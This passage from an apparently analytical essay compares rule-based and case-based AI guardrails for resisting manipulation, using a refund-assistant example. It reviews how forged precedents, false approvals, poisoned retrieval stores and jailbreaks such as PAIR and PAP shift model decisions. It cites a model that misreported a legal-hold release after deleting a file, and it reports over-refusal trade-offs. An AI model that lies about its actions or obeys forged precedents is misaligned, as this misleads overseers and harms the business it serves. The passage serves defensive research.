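An example of refusing a request that nearly qualified, such as the $104 request for a late parcel, could protect the shop better than restating the limit because it shows where an exception ends. If each case also includes the reason for the decision, the assistant can explain why a customer's comparison fails. If only cases on a closed list count, the assistant can disregard any others, much as courts disregard opinions that lawyers may not cite.

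There is good evidence that near-misses help, as long as they come with a matching approval. Tian and colleagues had a less affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, work through queues that contained both a permitted item and a similar prohibited one, then trained 11 of the other models on its replies. After this training, at least 99.9% of runs with a correct precedent had no violations, and the models still approved the permitted items at least as often as before.

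Leaving the permitted item out of the training queues weakened the result for all three models checked. Two of them still improved, but granite-4.2-8B's share of runs without a violation fell from 82% before any training to 42% after it. So training on refusals alone can make violations more common. On two new kinds of task, even the full method did not reliably remove the effect in two of the models. The precedents in these tests were genuine, and nobody chose them to deceive the model.

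Pairing harmful cases with similar harmless ones also helps a system that looks cases up. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard, a separate model that decides whether a request may reach the main one. The guard consults a store in which each entry describes a kind of attack, when to block it, and which similar requests are harmless. When the researchers removed the paired learning, wrongful refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on chat requests and from 6.3% to 26.2% on tasks for agents. Attacks succeeded only about two or three percentage points more often, so the harmless half of each pair mainly protected honest users.

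The evidence that stating reasons helps is weaker. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of a guard on the same data, one that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and one that did not. The version without reasoning was no less accurate. Na suggests that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, which seems plausible, since most harmful requests can be recognized without comparing two similar cases.

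When Choi and colleagues removed the written conditions for blocking and allowing requests, wrongful refusals on agent tasks rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, but attack success fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. The conditions had made the guard more permissive toward both honest users and attackers.

A model can also give a false reason. After deleting a file that was still under a legal hold, one model in Tian and colleagues' study wrote that the legal department had released such files, when it had released only an earlier one. Writing the true status beside each item removed at least 87% of the precedent's effect in every model tested this way. For the shop, a recorded reason such as "a manager approved this refund" helps only if the assistant checks whether a manager approved the next refund.

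Telling a model to consider only a closed list of factors doesn't ensure that it will. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, an instruction not to rely on past outcomes and to use only the written criteria and verified facts reduced the effect of the recorded outcomes from 39 points to 29. A milder instruction, which warned that some past decisions might be wrong and said to decide by the criteria, reduced it to 22. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this doesn't establish that the milder wording is better, but neither instruction came close to eliminating the effect.

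Software can do better by never passing a customer's precedents to the part of the system that decides. A shop that uses only rules can exclude them in the same way, so this advantage isn't specific to guidance by cases.

### Loopholes, definitions and invented exceptions

A customer can manipulate rules too. If refunds are limited to $100 per order, she can split a purchase into two orders. She can argue that $80 of the $180 she wants is compensation, not a refund. If the rule lets a manager raise the limit, she can falsely claim that a manager approved it.

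Caputo cites H.L.A. Hart's explanation for gaps in rules. People who write rules face a "relative ignorance of fact" and a "relative indeterminacy of aim". The shop hadn't foreseen that it would overcharge someone for delivery, so it had no reason to decide whether the limit should cover its own mistakes.

Cases are most useful against disputed definitions. If the casebook contains a decision that compensation counts toward the limit, the customer can't win by arguing that it doesn't. Cases help less with a loophole nobody has thought of, although a model might recognize a split order because it resembles one in the casebook. A fixed limit also resists being extended step by step, but a casebook does so only if the assistant's own approvals don't become new cases, as in the boundary model above.

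Neither rules nor cases can settle whether a claimed approval is real, and neither could a ranking of instructions by authority. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that if the input lacks the user's intention and the limits of the agent's authority, training on inputs and outputs can teach only a superficial substitute for safe action. Access to the manager's records will help the shop here, but more rules or cases won't.

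One response is to combine written rules with cases. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) reports that adding retrieved precedents to a rule-based checker of images improved results in all four areas it covered, by up to 2.4 points. The gains were largest in construction and advertising, where decisions more often depend on context that the rules don't mention. This test did not involve manipulation. In the approval experiment, the models had written criteria as well as cases, and the recorded outcomes still had a large effect. Developers who combine the two therefore have to specify whether rules or cases prevail when they conflict, and test whether the model complies.

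### Experiments with rules and cases under attack

Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI training method that teaches a model to identify the relevant safety rules and reason about them before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that the method is appealing because putting a complete policy in every prompt is slow, and the model can overlook the instruction it needs.

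Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared this use of detailed rules with a short general rule plus illustrative cases. They tested each approach in the prompt and through training on 500 examples. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request, and PAP, which rewrites the request to be persuasive. The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests.

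| Model and attack | Original model | Rules in prompt | Cases in prompt | Trained with rules | Trained with cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 44% | 78% | 72% | 38% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAP | 19% | 62% | 56% | 15% | 12% |
| Deepthought 8B, PAIR | 84% | 56% | 48% | 80% | 79% |
| Deepthought 8B, PAP | 49% | 27% | 20% | 40% | 31% |

The version with cases did better than the detailed rules in every row, though sometimes only slightly. For Llama, adding either version to the prompt made attacks much more successful than adding nothing. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison.

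That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cases, because the version with cases also replaced a long list of rules with a short rule, and no version had the short rule alone. Jin and colleagues think detailed rules draw a model's attention to the listed dangers and away from others. If so, the short rule might have done as well without the cases.

Simply training the models to refuse worked better than either method in three of the four rows. It cut PAP's success on Deepthought to 6%, but it made the models refuse many more safe requests.

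Jin and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, again with a short rule and cases. This lowered Llama's rates to 20% under PAIR and 8% under PAP. The share of safe but alarming-looking requests the model answered rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1%. The team did not try the same reinforcement learning with detailed rules, so the improvement may be due to the training method and not the cases.

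Other results favor written policies. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes training models directly from a written policy, which reduced attack success on AdvBench to zero in all three models tested, with fewer wrongful refusals than earlier training methods. *STAR-S* (2026) describes models that learn to reason about safety rules. Removing the general rules hardly changed one model's safety score under jailbreaks (from 93.6 to 92.9) but raised its wrongful refusals from 11.6% to 15.9%. Rules evidently don't have to make a model rigid, and general rules may make it more flexible.

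Separate guards show a similar trade-off. Choi and colleagues compared their case-based guard with ShieldAgent, which turns written policies into checkable rules. Under PAP, the case-based guard let through more harmful agent tasks than ShieldAgent (53% against 30%) but wrongly refused fewer harmless ones (14% against 54%). Under ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a request inside another task, the case-based guard both let through fewer harmful tasks (12% against 35%) and refused fewer harmless ones (10% against 52%). The two guards differ in many ways besides their use of rules and cases.

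*Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tested precedents for screening images under 11 policies. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.58 with every policy in its prompt and 0.73 with the most relevant precedents retrieved instead. F1 accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The precedents came from 16 labeled images per policy, so they gave the model information that policy definitions alone don't contain. The test images were ordinary material, not attacks on the guard.

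None of these experiments tests forged cases on models that differ only in whether they were taught by rules or by cases. The attacks mostly rephrase or disguise a harmful request. Learning from cases could help a model resist those attacks and still make it easier to mislead with a forged case.

### Training data, prompts and stores

The argument that cases make manipulation harder is strongest when the cases are in the training data. A customer can't add to them during a chat, and training can teach a model which examples to disregard, as Ackerman and Panickssery showed with many-shot attacks. The developer should include both forged cases that the assistant rejects and genuine ones that it follows, because training on genuine cases alone might make any case more persuasive, including a forged one. If the developer collects training cases from customers' conversations, an attacker could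 still slowly influence which cases the model learns from.

When the cases are in a fixed prompt, the argument that they make manipulation easier is stronger. The developer's cases and the customer's are in the same context window, often in the same format, and the customer's come later. Later examples tend to have more influence, and in the approval experiment the role label made little difference. The shop could write its cases as short summaries with reasons to make them look less like a pasted conversation, but a customer who learned the format could imitate it. A few cases in the prompt can still settle a common dispute, but they shouldn't be the only protection against an expensive mistake.

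Whether a searchable store of cases makes manipulation easier or harder depends mostly on who can write to it. Choi and colleagues tested this by planting false entries in their guard's store that made harmful requests look safe or safe requests look harmful. The strongest attacker knew the exact format and wrote directly to the store, and false entries made up as much as 20% of it.

Entries that called harmful requests safe had almost no effect. Attack success was 2.1% both before and after the strongest attacker planted them at the 20% rate. Entries that called safe requests harmful raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 32.1%. Choi and colleagues attribute the low attack success to the guard's use of retrieved entries as background rather than binding verdicts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same design failed to stop the wrongful refusals. The guard may have been more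 easily swayed toward judging a request dangerous than toward judging it safe.

The paper reports that false entries appeared in 3.5% to 9.2% of the retrieved "bundles". These percentages are probably shares of individual entries, with several retrieved for each request, because false entries in so few requests would not explain a 21-point rise in wrongful refusals. A false entry would then have been retrieved for many more requests than the percentages suggest, which makes the low attack success rate more impressive.

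Giving unverified entries a tenth of the normal weight in the search kept all the false ones out of the results, and wrongful refusals returned to 10.8%. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who had also seen the guard's prompt and might therefore write more effective entries.

Even harmless retrieved text can make a guard less reliable. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, added Wikipedia passages to harmful requests and found that five guards changed their verdicts 11% of the time on average. In 72% of those changes, a correct verdict became a wrong one. A single passage caused most of the effect. Every retrieved case therefore adds some risk of error along with its benefit, which is a reason to retrieve only a few close matches.

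Some systems add to their stores automatically. The instructions in *SafeCoEvo* (2026) allow a safety memory to record a lesson only after official feedback confirms a failure, and they forbid storing the text of an attack. These rules are close to a closed list, though they rely on the feedback being right. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes guards that update themselves from examples and notes that the safety of those examples is unresolved.

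If writing to a store is controlled and unverified entries get low weight, the argument that cases make manipulation harder seems stronger there too. Without those controls, a store is the worst of the three places, because one forged case can influence many later requests, whereas a forged case in a chat usually affects only that conversation.

### A direct test of forged precedents

A suitable experiment would start with one model and one policy. The researchers would decide a large set of refund requests in advance, then teach the same decisions to three copies of the model, one by rules, one by cases and one by both. A fourth copy would get equally long training on unrelated material. The design could follow OpenAI's controlled comparison in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which changed only the safety-training method and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training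 and the rest of the training data the same.

Each version needs the same number of requests and about the same amount of text, so that the version with both forms doesn't get twice as much training. The rules should also be equally detailed wherever they appear, which would avoid the problem in Jin and colleagues' comparison.

The researchers would then test each version against three kinds of manipulation. Between one and several hundred forged cases would appear in user messages, assistant messages and tool results. False approvals would be attributed to a manager, the developer or another agent. Stepwise extension would start from a refund the policy allows and move toward one it prohibits. The researchers should also test invented exceptions to written rules, since attacks that use only forged cases might favor the model taught by rules.

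Each attack needs a legitimate counterpart, because a model could otherwise pass the test by refusing everything. The forged case would be paired with a genuine one from the shop's records that applies, the false approval with a real one that the software has verified, and the gradual series with one that stays within the policy. Replacing the attack with harmless text of the same length would show how much of any effect comes from the longer context alone.

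The main result would be how much a forged case changes each version's behavior. Let A be the rate of wrongful approvals with the forged case and B the rate without it. The extra influence that comes from teaching by cases is

extra influence = (A − B for the model taught by cases) − (A − B for the model taught by rules)

Suppose forged cases raise the rate of wrongful approvals from 5% to 15% in the model taught by rules and from 3% to 18% in the model taught by cases. The extra influence is 15 − 10 = 5 points, which would support the worry about forged cases, even though the model taught by cases did better when nobody attacked it. The shop's choice of model would depend on how often customers forge cases. With these numbers, the model taught by cases makes fewer wrongful approvals as long as forged cases accompany less than 40% of prohibited requests.

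To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need roughly 1,100 independent requests for each of the four rates. Sending the same requests to both models would probably reduce that number. The researchers should repeat the training several times, because two models trained in the same way can differ by chance. They should also let some attackers adapt to each model, because testing only a fixed set of forged cases would provide little evidence about what happens once customers learn which ones work.

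The same test could then compare the three places to put cases. If forged cases gained influence only when the developer's cases were in the prompt, the shop could keep its casebook but move it out of the prompt. If forged cases also gained influence after the model was trained on cases, the developer would need to add more examples of rejected forgeries to the training data, or go back to rules for decisions where a mistake is expensive.
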